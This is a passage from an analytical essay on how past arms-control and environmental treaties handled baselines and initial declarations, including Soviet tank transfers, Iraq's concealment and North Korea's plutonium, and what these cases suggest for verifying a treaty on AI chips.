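The *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) says that the Soviet Union moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals between January 1989 and the treaty's signing. Units in the east received 8,000 of the tanks and 11,200 of the armoured vehicles. Most of the artillery went into storage. The table compares these numbers with the fall in Soviet holdings in the treaty area, using the Soviet government's own figures.

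| | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area, July 1988 | 41,580 | 57,800 | 42,400 |
| Declared in the area, November 1990 | 20,694 | 29,348 | 13,828 |
| Fall | 20,886 | 28,452 | 28,572 |
| Moved beyond the Urals | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 |
| Left to explain | 4,486 | 12,552 | 3,572 |

This is the same calculation as a chip balance. Soviet diplomats said their army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989, which would account for most of the remainder in the first column. The gap for armoured vehicles is much larger. About 3,400 of them belonged to forces that the Soviet Union refused to count. The negotiators also agreed on a definition of the category only in 1990, so the first two rows may not cover the same vehicles.

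Moscow gave three reasons for the move: its unilateral cuts, its withdrawal from Eastern Europe and a new defensive doctrine. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee accepted that the cuts and withdrawal agreements explained part of it, but added that the Soviet military wanted to avoid destroying the equipment. The scale of the move supports the committee's view, since Gorbachev had promised to remove 8,500 artillery pieces and the army moved almost three times as many. Withdrawal explains why tanks left Hungary or East Germany, but not why the army sent them past the Urals instead of keeping them in western Russia.

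Accounts of the timing differ. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, a chapter in a history of the treaty, places the transfers in the final months of the talks. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, a critical paper from a conservative think tank, says most of the equipment moved within weeks. According to Soviet figures, however, about 85% of the fall in holdings had happened by 1 August 1990. If those figures are right, much of the equipment left while negotiators were still arguing about definitions.

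US officials had expected the treaty to make the Soviet Union destroy about 100,000 weapons, but the final requirement was about 23,000. The committee thought the only practical alternative would have been to negotiate faster. An earlier baseline date would also have covered the weapons, but Moscow would have had to accept it.

### What Western governments saw

The move was not secret. Before the treaty was finished, the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow Arms for Arms Control* raised the suspicion that large numbers of tanks had gone behind the Urals. On 13 October 1990, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze sent US secretary of state James Baker a letter with detailed figures. US officials that month cut their forecast of the weapons to be destroyed from 100,000 to 50,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22 Nations Sign Pact to Slash Europe Arsenals* (1990).

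The November figures still surprised U.S. officials, mainly because of their effect on inspections. The treaty based each country's inspection quota on its number of "objects of verification", such as regiments and depots. U.S. officials had expected more than 1,900 of these in the Soviet Union, but the Soviet data implied fewer than half as many. The annual quota was 10% of the total, so it would fall from about 190 inspections to fewer than 95. By emptying bases, the Soviet army had reduced the number of weapons it had to destroy and the number of inspections it had to accept.

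American intelligence at first believed that the Soviet Union had left up to 40,000 weapons out of its declaration. The estimate then fell sharply, but officials disagreed about how far. Critics of the treaty, in additional views printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee report, put it at 18,000, with firm evidence for about 4,000. The chief US negotiator, James Woolsey, testified that about 800 aircraft and 800 pieces of ground equipment were still missing from the declaration. He added that a further number "in the very low thousands" had probably neither left the area nor been destroyed by the day of signature.

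Some weapons were still being moved out when the count took place. The acting head of the CIA told the committee that some shipments reached their destinations about a month after signature, and that items the Soviet Union claimed to have eliminated were still in the area. Under the treaty's formula, the Soviet Union should have counted them.

According to the critics, analysts reportedly counted military units inside the treaty area, because most equipment there stood in sheds. In the eastern depots, where most of it stood in the open, they could count individual weapons. Analysts could check each count against the other, but they could not tell from either exactly what had been in a shed on 19 November. Inspectors could not find out either, because they had no right of entry until the treaty took effect 20 months later.

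The critics wanted to add the missing 18,000 weapons to the Soviet reduction, raising it from 19,670 to 37,670. Most US officials preferred to calculate the reduction from the Soviet declaration. As a compromise, the committee decided that the United States would keep asking for clarification and would seek further reductions if the president found that a country had held more than it declared.

### Army divisions that joined the navy

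The Soviet figures also left out weapons that had stayed in place. The high command had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and the coastal defence forces, and argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. The high command also excluded armoured personnel carriers that guarded the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate nuclear missiles.

| Force | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
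|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

The Soviet argument had some basis, because the negotiators had agreed to leave naval forces out of the talks. But Article III of the treaty counted every weapon of the listed types in the area unless it fell under a specific exception, such as those for weapons awaiting export or in a museum. No exception covered weapons owned by naval forces. All 21 other signatories, including Soviet allies, rejected the Soviet reading.

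The negotiators had guarded against this trick for aircraft but not for tanks. A separate declaration limited any one country to 400 land-based naval planes, partly to stop the Soviet Union from transferring aircraft from its air force to its navy.

*Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a US government commentary on the eventual settlement, says that the first Soviet declaration left out more than 6,000 items. In its February 1991 correction, Moscow agreed to count the items held by a paramilitary training organisation, along with the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces. That left almost 5,500 in dispute. The Soviet Union had relabelled these items but had not hidden them, and it had stated which forces held them, so the other governments could argue over a known number.

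### What the settlement of June 1991 required

The United States' one strong means of pressure was refusing to ratify. In February 1991, Baker said that President George H. W. Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. The British government viewed the two Soviet moves differently. A minister told Parliament that the stockpile east of the Urals was "not illegal under the treaty" but worrying, and rejected the claim about naval units, according to Hansard (1991).

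In May, Gorbachev sent the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with new proposals. Bush restated the Western position to him (Popadiuk 1991, *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Popadiuk on the President's Meeting*). The foreign ministers reached a deal in Lisbon on 1 June, and all the signatories endorsed it two weeks later.

The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) contains the legally binding part. The navy could keep its tanks, but the Soviet Union had to make equal cuts of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, in addition to the reductions it already owed. Half of the tanks and artillery pieces had to be destroyed or converted inside the treaty area. When American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 is 466.5, the Soviet negotiators said it was absurd to destroy half a tank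 and agreed to 467.

Some of the other terms were lenient. The rocket forces' 1,701 carriers stayed outside the treaty's limits, but their number could not grow. The Soviet Union could exclude another 753 armoured vehicles from the count by replacing the seats along one side with ammunition racks, which turned them into a model the treaty did not limit. Other countries could ask to inspect the naval units but had no guaranteed right of entry. In future, all listed weapons on land in the area would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the treaty or its associated statements provided otherwise. This wording let both sides keep their own interpretations of Article III.

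Moscow made only a political promise about the weapons beyond the Urals. It said it would destroy or convert 14,500 of the 57,300 by the end of 1995, and would not keep the rest as a strategic reserve or store them in sets ready for military units. It also promised "sufficient visible evidence" of destruction. Foreign inspectors had no right to visit, so in practice this meant leaving the results where satellites could see them.

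Six weeks before the deadline, the Russian general Dmitri Kharchenko announced that Russia would miss it because it lacked the money. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, reported his figures.

| | Promised | Destroyed by November 1995 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 6,000 | 1,141 | 19% |
| Armoured vehicles | 1,500 | 608 | 41% |
| Artillery | 7,000 | 2,709 | 39% |
| Total | 14,500 | 4,458 | 31% |

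Five years after signature, Russia had destroyed about 8% of the weapons the Soviet Union had moved. Kharchenko argued that the rest posed no threat because weather and neglect had made them useless. The other governments had already ratified the treaty, so they could no longer withhold ratification. In May 1996 they accepted a new deadline of 2000, according to *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*. Russia promised to display the weathered vehicles with their hatches and engine covers open, and to let foreign experts examine them before it scrapped them.

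Inspectors could watch every reduction inside the treaty area, but the collapse of the Soviet Union made the tanks harder to count. *Reduction Years*, another chapter of the same history, reports that in December 1992 the successor states declared reductions that fell 1,789 tanks short of the original Soviet total of 7,575. Much of this gap arose without any plan to hide tanks. Wars in the Caucasus had destroyed some, armed groups outside government control held others, and Russian troops had left behind broken equipment that no government wanted to claim.

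### The missiles that three allies kept

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the treaty's first figures covered what each side held on 1 November 1987, five weeks before signature. The Soviet Union declared 200 SS-23 mobile missiles at signature and 239 when the treaty took effect. It said in October 1989 that it had destroyed them all.

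In early 1990, East Germany disclosed that it had its own SS-23s and was destroying them. The Roanoke Times' *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990) reported that an American military mission travelling by car had photographed what appeared to be a battalion of the missiles with East German markings. When the United States asked, the Soviet Union confirmed that it had also supplied them to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

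Early estimates of the number ranged from fewer than 50 to about 100. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, gives a total of 72 in the three countries. Adding the 239 that the Soviets declared makes 311, so the Soviet list covered only 77% of the SS-23s now known.

Whether the transfer broke the treaty depended first on its date. The treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and the three allies were not parties. The Soviet Union therefore did not have to destroy missiles it had handed over before signature, but a transfer after signature would have been a violation. An official told reporters that East Germany had received its missiles in 1985, according to a later article in the Roanoke Times (1990).

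The US government nevertheless found in 1991 that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith by concealing what amounted to a programme of cooperation with its allies. It also found a "probable" violation of the treaty's elimination rules. These rules covered re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads, once such a programme released them, and the Soviet Union had apparently not destroyed them as required.

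West Germany owned Pershing IA missiles that it controlled jointly with the United States, which made the American position awkward. The United States had insisted on keeping them out of the treaty, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised separately to destroy them. Hafemeister, who worked for the Senate committee at the time, says American negotiators never asked about similar Soviet arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershings. In *The SS-23 Issue*, Congressman Hyde (1990) saw hypocrisy in Soviet officials protesting about missiles everyone knew of while concealing their own transfers, but he accepted that transfers before signature would not technically have broken the treaty.

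Judging by the East German date, the transfer was probably lawful, at least for those missiles, and the deception was in not disclosing it. The transfer stayed secret partly because American intelligence had so little to check the declaration against. A 1988 Pentagon publication put the Soviet stock at "over 75", an estimate too low to reveal that anything was missing from a declaration of 200.

The INF inspectors did not find the missiles because they checked only Soviet and American holdings at declared sites. The missiles' existence became known after communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe and the new governments began to answer questions. The allies later destroyed their missiles by their own decision, without INF inspections.

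### How chips differ from tanks

A tank in Siberia was much less dangerous to Western Europe than one in East Germany. The Pentagon reportedly thought the Soviet Union would need two years to rebuild a threatening force from the weapons it had moved. Moving them therefore achieved part of the treaty's purpose, which helps to explain why the Senate committee reacted so calmly. Moving chips brings no such benefit, because a developer can use a cluster in another country over a network, as Chinese firms already do in Southeast Asia. The parties to an AI agreement would therefore have less reason to tolerate relocation.

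Chips are also far easier to store out of sight. The Soviet army left thousands of tanks in the open, where satellites could count them. It moved 57,300 weapons in all, and that many H100s would fit into about 7,200 servers, which a large warehouse could hold. But running them would take about 40 megawatts for the chips alone, plus cooling. That is well above the size at which MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably find a site. Satellites could therefore help find a large working cluster, but would be much less useful for finding chips in storage.

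The SS-23s are the closer comparison for a small reserve of chips. If the East German date is right, the missiles stayed in an allied country for about five years without the United States noticing, until a change of government exposed them. Chips hidden in a friendly country could be exposed the same way.

The 1991 bargain also depended on conditions that might not recur. Moscow wanted the treaty, Washington could hold it back, and both knew roughly how many weapons were at stake, largely because the Soviet Union had supplied the figures. Disclosing them did it little harm while the move was lawful. Chip owners who move their chips before a treaty is signed might be equally open if disclosure carries no penalty. If they keep quiet, as Moscow did about the SS-23s, negotiators would have to discover the move before they could bargain over it.

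## First weapons declarations by Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Moscow told other governments about most of the weapons it had moved before the CFE Treaty, but Iraq, North Korea and South Africa had kept their nuclear programmes secret. Inspectors therefore had to test each country's first declaration with little idea of what might be missing. Iraq's declaration was false, North Korea's did not fit the physical evidence, and South Africa's was consistent with its factory records.

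The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, checked all three countries' nuclear declarations. In Iraq, a UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with missiles and chemical and biological weapons until another commission, UNMOVIC, replaced it in 1999.

### Iraq's 15 days

On 3 April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any nuclear material it could use in weapons. It had to accept the destruction or removal of all of these under international supervision. Inspectors could also visit places that Iraq had not listed.

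Iraq met the deadline. Its declaration of 18 April listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denied that there was a biological weapons programme, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), by Thorne, who led one of the inspection teams, describes how the nuclear part of the declaration grew over the following months.

| Date in 1991 | What Iraq declared or admitted |
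|---|---|
| 18 April | No nuclear material usable in weapons |
| 27 April | Some material and facilities unknown to the IAEA |
| 7 July | Three methods of enriching uranium, and work on separating plutonium |
| 14 July | The factories that made the equipment |
| 28 July | More nuclear material |
| 14 October | Research on nuclear weapons themselves |
| 21 October | A site built to serve the weapons work |

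Iraq had moved much of its weapons-making equipment out of its usual buildings before anyone asked for a declaration. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) reports that the Iraqi authorities had ordered weapons plants to evacuate their essential equipment by 15 January 1991, two days before the war began. They wanted to protect the equipment from bombing, but moving it also made it easier to leave out of a declaration.

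The first nuclear inspectors arrived in mid-May, almost four weeks after the declaration, and UNSCOM began its first chemical inspection on 9 June. Iraq removed records, altered equipment and renovated buildings at its biological sites before any inspector came, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005). At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, inspectors saw signs that someone had wrecked buildings further after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere over them.

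Some evidence was too large to remove. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said made transformers, the first team noticed a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets. Experts who had worked on the American wartime bomb project studied the team's photographs, and Tarmiya proved to be a uranium enrichment plant. Similarly, the owner of a secret data centre could remove the chips before a visit, but would find it much harder to explain why an empty hall had a 40-megawatt power connection.

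### The convoy of June 1991

The machines at Tarmiya, called calutrons, use very large magnets to separate uranium atoms by weight. Shortly after the first team left Iraq, reconnaissance photographs showed people digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha, and a second team went to look for them. Iraqi guards turned the inspectors away from the Abu Gharaib barracks on 23 and 25 June, according to the United Nations' *Field Coverage*. When the guards let them in on 26 June, the equipment was gone.

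Two days later, the team arrived at another military camp without warning. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues chased it by car and found nearly 100 heavy vehicles loaded with calutron parts, some of them uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the convoy. On 7 July, with the Security Council threatening further measures, Iraq declared its enrichment programme and nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium.

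Chips would be easier to move unnoticed than magnets. If a lorry holds 100 servers with eight H100 chips each, ten lorries could carry 8,000 chips. The inspectors in Iraq also had help that a treaty might not provide. Foreign governments photographed the sites between visits, and Iraq had agreed after its defeat to let inspectors go anywhere.

### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

In early July 1991, according to Iraqi officials, Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel ordered the destruction of weapons that Iraq had not declared. Kamel was President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and ran the military industries. The officials told inspectors that Iraq had kept the weapons for about two months because it feared for its survival. They said it then wanted to get rid of anything that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM", but the destruction prolonged the process by years.

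Iraq admitted in March 1992 that it had secretly destroyed missiles it had not declared. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) reports that Iraq declared 48 missiles in 1991 and destroyed another 85 in secret, so its first declaration left out almost two thirds of the missile force. Iraq also broke the rule that inspectors must supervise destruction, a rule that MIRI's draft would apply to chips.

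To see why this caused so much trouble, suppose a country owned 100 missiles, declared 40 and later said it had blown up the other 60 in the desert. Inspectors searching the country would find none of the 60 whether it had destroyed them or hidden them well. More searching makes hidden missiles less likely but cannot rule them out. Evidence from the destruction could settle the question, but Iraq had kept hardly any. In a 1997 letter quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq said it had carried out the work "entirely unrecorded" because it had not expected to have to prove it to anybody.

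Iraq also added false details to a story that was mostly true. It said it had destroyed 15 special warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but an aerial photograph from that day showed no warheads and no activity. It also said it had destroyed some missile launchers in July, then changed the date to October after UNSCOM compared the claim with its photographs. Iraqi officials had coached witnesses to support the July date until August 1997. They also moved fragments between destruction sites. After this, inspectors had little reason to accept Iraq's undocumented claims, even the true ones.

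Iraq imported 819 Scud missiles, 441 before 1986 and 378 more by 1988. Inspectors eventually dug up the remains of the missiles Iraq had destroyed in secret and compared the serial numbers on the parts with a list from the supplier. By 1997 they had accounted for 817. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, also concluded that only two were missing.

Most other weapons had no such list. The table combines UNMOVIC's results with UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), which contained its final report on disarmament.

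| What Iraq said it had destroyed | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imported Scuds | Supplier's serial numbers, excavated parts | 817 of 819 accounted for, including those fired |
| Seven missiles built in Iraq | An entry in an inventory, no remains | Unresolved in 1999 |
| Over 1,000 aerial bombs of one type | Badly damaged fragments | About 500 unresolved in 1999 |
| Over 500 tonnes of missile fuel | No inventory | Unresolved in 1999 |
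| The nerve agent VX | Chemical traces, incomplete records | Quantity never confirmed |

UNSCOM asked Iraq what had happened to the tail sections for its aerial bombs. Every bomb needed one, so the number of tails would set an upper limit on how many bombs Iraq could have made.

Iraq's account of the weapons it had fired in battle was also in doubt. In July 1998, inspectors found a document on its use of chemical weapons during the 1980s, according to which Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer bombs than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document back and refused to return it. If the document was right, thousands of bombs that Iraq counted as used could still have existed in 1991.

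The next month, Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or certify that it had none. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the most important information and the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for disclosing it. The refusal was reasonable, but it left Iraq with a duty it could no longer fully perform. In March 2003, UNMOVIC still had about 100 unresolved questions, which it sorted into 29 groups.

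Witnesses might have answered some of these questions. Iraq had recently named many people who took part in the destruction, but UNMOVIC interviewed only a handful before leaving the country that month, according to a statement by its chairman, Hans Blix, published by the Acronym Institute. Blix added that fear of the regime made every interview less credible.

After the invasion, nobody found stockpiles of chemical weapons. UNMOVIC concluded in 2006 that Iraq had apparently declared the vast majority of the chemical weapons left in 1991, and that inspectors had identified them and overseen their destruction. Small numbers may have survived by mistake. Some chemical shells had ordinary markings, so even the Iraqi army could not always tell them from conventional shells.

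### Clean samples and foreign invoices

The biological programme stayed hidden much longer than the calutrons. Inspectors visited its main factory, Al Hakam, in September 1991 and took samples from the equipment, but a laboratory found no trace of biological weapons in them. Iraq called the factory a civilian plant. Inspectors returned in each of the next three years and became suspicious because it had air defences, bunkers and poor commercial prospects. But its safety equipment seemed too basic for dangerous germs, and they found no proof.

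Foreign trade records showed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than it could explain. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but still denied having put them into weapons. Kamel fled to Jordan in August. Iraq then blamed him for the concealment, handed over boxes of documents stored at his chicken farm and made further admissions. UNSCOM had to withdraw earlier conclusions that had relied on Iraq's word.

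The negative samples had done some harm, because they made a wrong answer look scientific. UNMOVIC later recommended taking samples early, from many places, and sending them to more than one laboratory. An inspector who finds an empty server room should be similarly careful, because the visit shows only that the chips are not there. The inspector can use the manufacturer's invoice to find out how many chips there should be.

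### North Korea's plutonium

In December 1985, North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. Its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect only on 10 April 1992. For more than six years, the government knew it would have to declare its nuclear material but did not yet have to let inspectors in to check a full list of it.

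North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992. In it, the country declared about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb requires. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and chemically extract the plutonium, leaving radioactive waste that still contains a little plutonium. Inspectors can compare the mixture of plutonium isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) in the product and the waste. This mixture depends on how the fuel was used. The longer fuel spends in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240. If the declared product and waste came from the same fuel, their mixtures should match.

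A laboratory can also estimate when the separation took place. One standard method works as follows:

1. Separation removes nearly all the americium from the plutonium, which sets the clock to zero.
2. Plutonium-241 then decays into americium-241. Half of it does so in about 14.3 years.
3. The laboratory counts the atoms of americium-241 for each remaining atom of plutonium-241. Call this ratio *R*.
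4. The time since separation is given by

age in years = 14.3 × log₂(1 + R)

*R* is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. A sample taken in mid-1992 from plutonium separated in mid-1990 should therefore have an *R* of about 0.10. A result of 0.16 would suggest separation in 1989.

Mixed samples can give a misleading date. If a plant blended equal amounts of plutonium from 1989 and 1991, *R* would again be about 0.10, as if all of it dated from 1990. Inspectors therefore need samples from several places, where traces of different batches may not have mixed. Americium left behind by a poor separation also makes plutonium look older than it is.

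The IAEA found that North Korea's plutonium product did not match its waste, so there was probably more of each somewhere. Blix, then the agency's director general, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993). The analyses also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times instead of once, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

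### The two suspected waste sites

Inspectors looked for waste to find out how much plutonium North Korea had made, because waste is much harder to hide than the plutonium itself. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the waste from ten kilograms would nearly fill an Olympic swimming pool.

Satellite photographs from another government pointed to two places near the plant. Two IAEA officials visited one of them in September 1992 and saw only military equipment in what their hosts described as a one-storey building. Photographs taken during construction showed another storey underneath, which landscaping had since hidden. Workers had disguised the second place, which was laid out like a waste store, by covering the ground with earth, removing the road and planting trees, but an analyst with the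 older photographs could still recognise it.

North Korea said both sites were military and objected to the use of third-party intelligence. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) sets out the agency's answer: military ownership did not exempt a site if there was reason to think it held relevant evidence, and the agency's own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration.

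On 9 February 1993, nine months after the initial report, Blix formally requested a special inspection, which gives the IAEA access beyond its routine visits. The agency had never used this power at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement.

The samples revealed a problem within months, but inspectors could not determine its size without access. IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) said that the agency still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

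### South Africa's factory records

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. In early 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled. Workers melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the country's atomic energy corporation. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its initial report on 30 October. The report covered the uranium, but South Africa did not yet reveal that much of it had come from weapons.

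Inspectors began work in November 1991. They could weigh and analyse the declared uranium, but they also had to establish whether there should have been more, so they used the operating records of the plant that had produced it from the late 1970s until 1990.

An enrichment plant takes in uranium with a small share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and sorts it into a richer product and poorer leftovers. It does not create or destroy uranium-235. If inspectors know how much uranium went in, and the share of uranium-235 in each stream, they can calculate the output:

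product = feed × (feed share − leftover share) ÷ (product share − leftover share)

Suppose a plant used 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 0.711% uranium-235, to make uranium enriched to 90%. It produced about 347 kilograms if the leftovers contained 0.40% uranium-235, and about 403 kilograms if they contained 0.35%. A difference of 0.05 percentage points in the leftovers therefore changes the estimate of production by 56 kilograms, roughly the amount in one South African weapon. Real plants also stop and restart, lose material and leave some in pipes, which adds further errors.

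The IAEA's first calculations for South Africa, reported in September 1992, showed apparent discrepancies. On 24 March 1993, President de Klerk told parliament about the weapons, and the agency sent experts to examine the former weapons programme as well. South African officials opened the programme's buildings and let the inspectors question its staff. In September 1993, almost two years after the inspections began, the agency concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the enrichment plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration.

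The word "consistent" allowed for uncertainty in the old measurements, so the calculation could not exclude a small hidden stock. The inspectors trusted the result partly because the plant's daily records agreed with one another and with the accounts of people who had worked there. Forging more than a decade of entries on feed, product, leftovers and stoppages would have been difficult, especially since the inspectors could analyze the uranium.

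South Africa had also dismantled its weapons without foreign witnesses, and it destroyed most of the design documents. This caused fewer problems than in Iraq because the uranium, the hardest part to make, still existed, so inspectors did not have to rely on anyone's account of what had happened to it.

### What each check relied on

| | Iraq | North Korea | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | Magnets, excavated missile parts | Plutonium and waste samples | Surviving uranium |
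| Records | Suppliers' lists, seized documents | Too few to explain the samples | Daily plant records |
| Cooperation | Partial, mostly under pressure | Good at first, then refused | Extensive, fullest after March 1993 |
| Outside information | Aerial photographs, a defector | Satellite photographs | Less important |
| Outcome | Missiles nearly settled by 1997, other questions open in 2003 | Unresolved in 2002 | Accepted in September 1993 |

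Cooperation made the largest difference to how long the checks took. Thorne noticed this within Iraq too, where staff cooperated completely on a subject once their leaders had decided to end the deception about it. Kamel's defection helped because it led the government to change its story, but inspectors could not have planned for that.

Before the war, IAEA inspectors made routine visits to Tuwaitha twice a year, but the buildings Iraq had declared there covered little more than a quarter of the site. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that this inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened it after Iraq came close to building a bomb. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems that followed, and argues that an AI agreement could likewise start with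 incomplete verification if it included powers to close the gaps later.

### Serial numbers instead of isotopes

Chips have nothing like the americium clock. A processor that trained a secret model last year looks much like one that spent the year on customer accounts. Inspectors can use its serial number to find the factory's record of when it was made and to trace the first buyer, but not to learn what it has computed since.

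AI computing has only a partial equivalent to South Africa's enrichment records. Inspectors can count chips in and out of a data centre much as they count uranium, but computing leaves no physical by-product to weigh, as enrichment does. An operator can delete the log of a training run, and the remaining evidence may be an electricity bill consistent with many kinds of work.

The Scuds are the best precedent for counting chips because they were manufactured goods with serial numbers, and the supplier had kept its own list. If inspectors accounted for 2 million chips as completely as for the Scuds, they would miss about 4,900, far fewer than the 30,000 that the search in Plan A would miss.

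Chips would probably be harder to account for than Iraq's Scud missiles, because many chips change hands after the first sale. Identifying the Scuds also took about six years, and many chips would be obsolete by then. A missile engine's serial number may still be readable after an explosion and years in the ground, but an industrial shredder can leave nothing of a chip to identify. An owner who wants to retire chips before a treaty takes effect would do better to store them for inspectors, or at least have an outside witness record each serial number as the chips are destroyed.

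Iraq's seven home-built missiles suggest that serial numbers would be least useful for chips that a country makes itself. Inspectors could ask Nvidia, an American company, and its Taiwanese manufacturer for production records that China does not control. But China could influence both the declaration and the production records for chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. Inspectors could still use foreign parts to limit how many chips China could plausibly have made, as the tail sections might have done for Iraq's bombs. For example, Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory limits how many Ascend 910Cs it could have built, but this check will become weaker as Chinese factories make more of their own memory.

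## Baseline years in the ozone and HFC treaties

Iraq and North Korea had reason to declare too little, because inspectors would examine or destroy what they declared. The treaties on refrigerant gases create the opposite temptation. Under them, a country's baseline determines how much gas its companies may go on making and using:

yearly limit = baseline × permitted percentage

At 90%, every extra 10,000 tonnes that a country's companies use in each baseline year add 9,000 tonnes to its yearly limit.

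The treaties cover three families of gases. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy the ozone layer. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced many CFCs and do less damage. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which began to replace HCFCs, do not damage the ozone layer. But they warm the climate, often thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Governments therefore express HFC limits in tonnes of CO₂-equivalent.

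The treaties define a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A tonne of gas counts as consumed in the year a company makes or imports it, even if it sits in a tank for years, so companies can raise their country's consumption figure by stockpiling gas.

| Rule | Adopted | Baseline years | First limit | Time from adoption to the end of the baseline years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
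| CFCs, Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | 1986 | 1989 | None |
| HFCs, US company shares | Law in December 2020, rule in October 2021 | 2011–2019 | 2022 | None |
| HCFCs, developing countries | September 2007 | 2009–2010 | 2013 | 39 months |
| HFCs, most developing countries | October 2016 | 2020–2022 | 2024 | 74 months |

### Years that were already over

The original text of the *Montreal Protocol* limited each country's consumption of the main CFCs to its 1986 level. In a negotiating paper, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had assumed a limit at the "1986 level or at another similar level", without explaining the choice. By the time governments signed, 1986 was over, so no company could add to its output for that year.

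The treaty made one exception, for unfinished factories. According to the text published by Japan's industry ministry, METI, a country could add a new plant's output to its 1986 production if the plant met three conditions. It had to be under construction or under contract before the treaty was signed on 16 September 1987, provided for in national legislation before 1 January 1987, and finished by the end of 1990. A company that ordered a factory in response to the treaty would have missed the first two deadlines.

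The United States used past years for HFCs at two levels. Congress fixed the national total in a 2020 law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act. The consumption baseline is

average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 + 15% of HCFC consumption in 1989 + 0.42% of CFC consumption in 1989

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then divided the permitted amount among companies. In its first rule, EPA (2021) averaged each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019 and gave the company a share in proportion to that average. It left out 2020 because it had not finished checking that year's data. The agency also thought that a company might have stockpiled in any of these years, and that averaging would reduce the effect.

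Suppose two companies each import 100 tonnes in a normal year, but one imports 300 tonnes in 2021. The table shows how much of the national total would go to that company.

| Method | Share of the company that imported extra |
|---|---|
| Highest single year, 2021 included | 75% |
| Average of three highest years, 2021 included | 62.5% |
| Average of three highest years, ending in 2019 | 50% |

Averaging halves the company's gain in this example, and the earlier cut-off removes it. The law had already fixed the national total of gas, so the other company would have lost whatever this one gained.

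Baselines built on old data can also stop matching the market. The United States exported more HFCs in 2011–2013 than it did later, so its production baseline was much higher than its consumption baseline. EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026) finds that production has since stayed well below its cap, while consumption has come close to its cap. Some customers and suppliers complained that shares based on 2011–2019 data reflected a market that no longer existed.

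### Stockpiling before the limits

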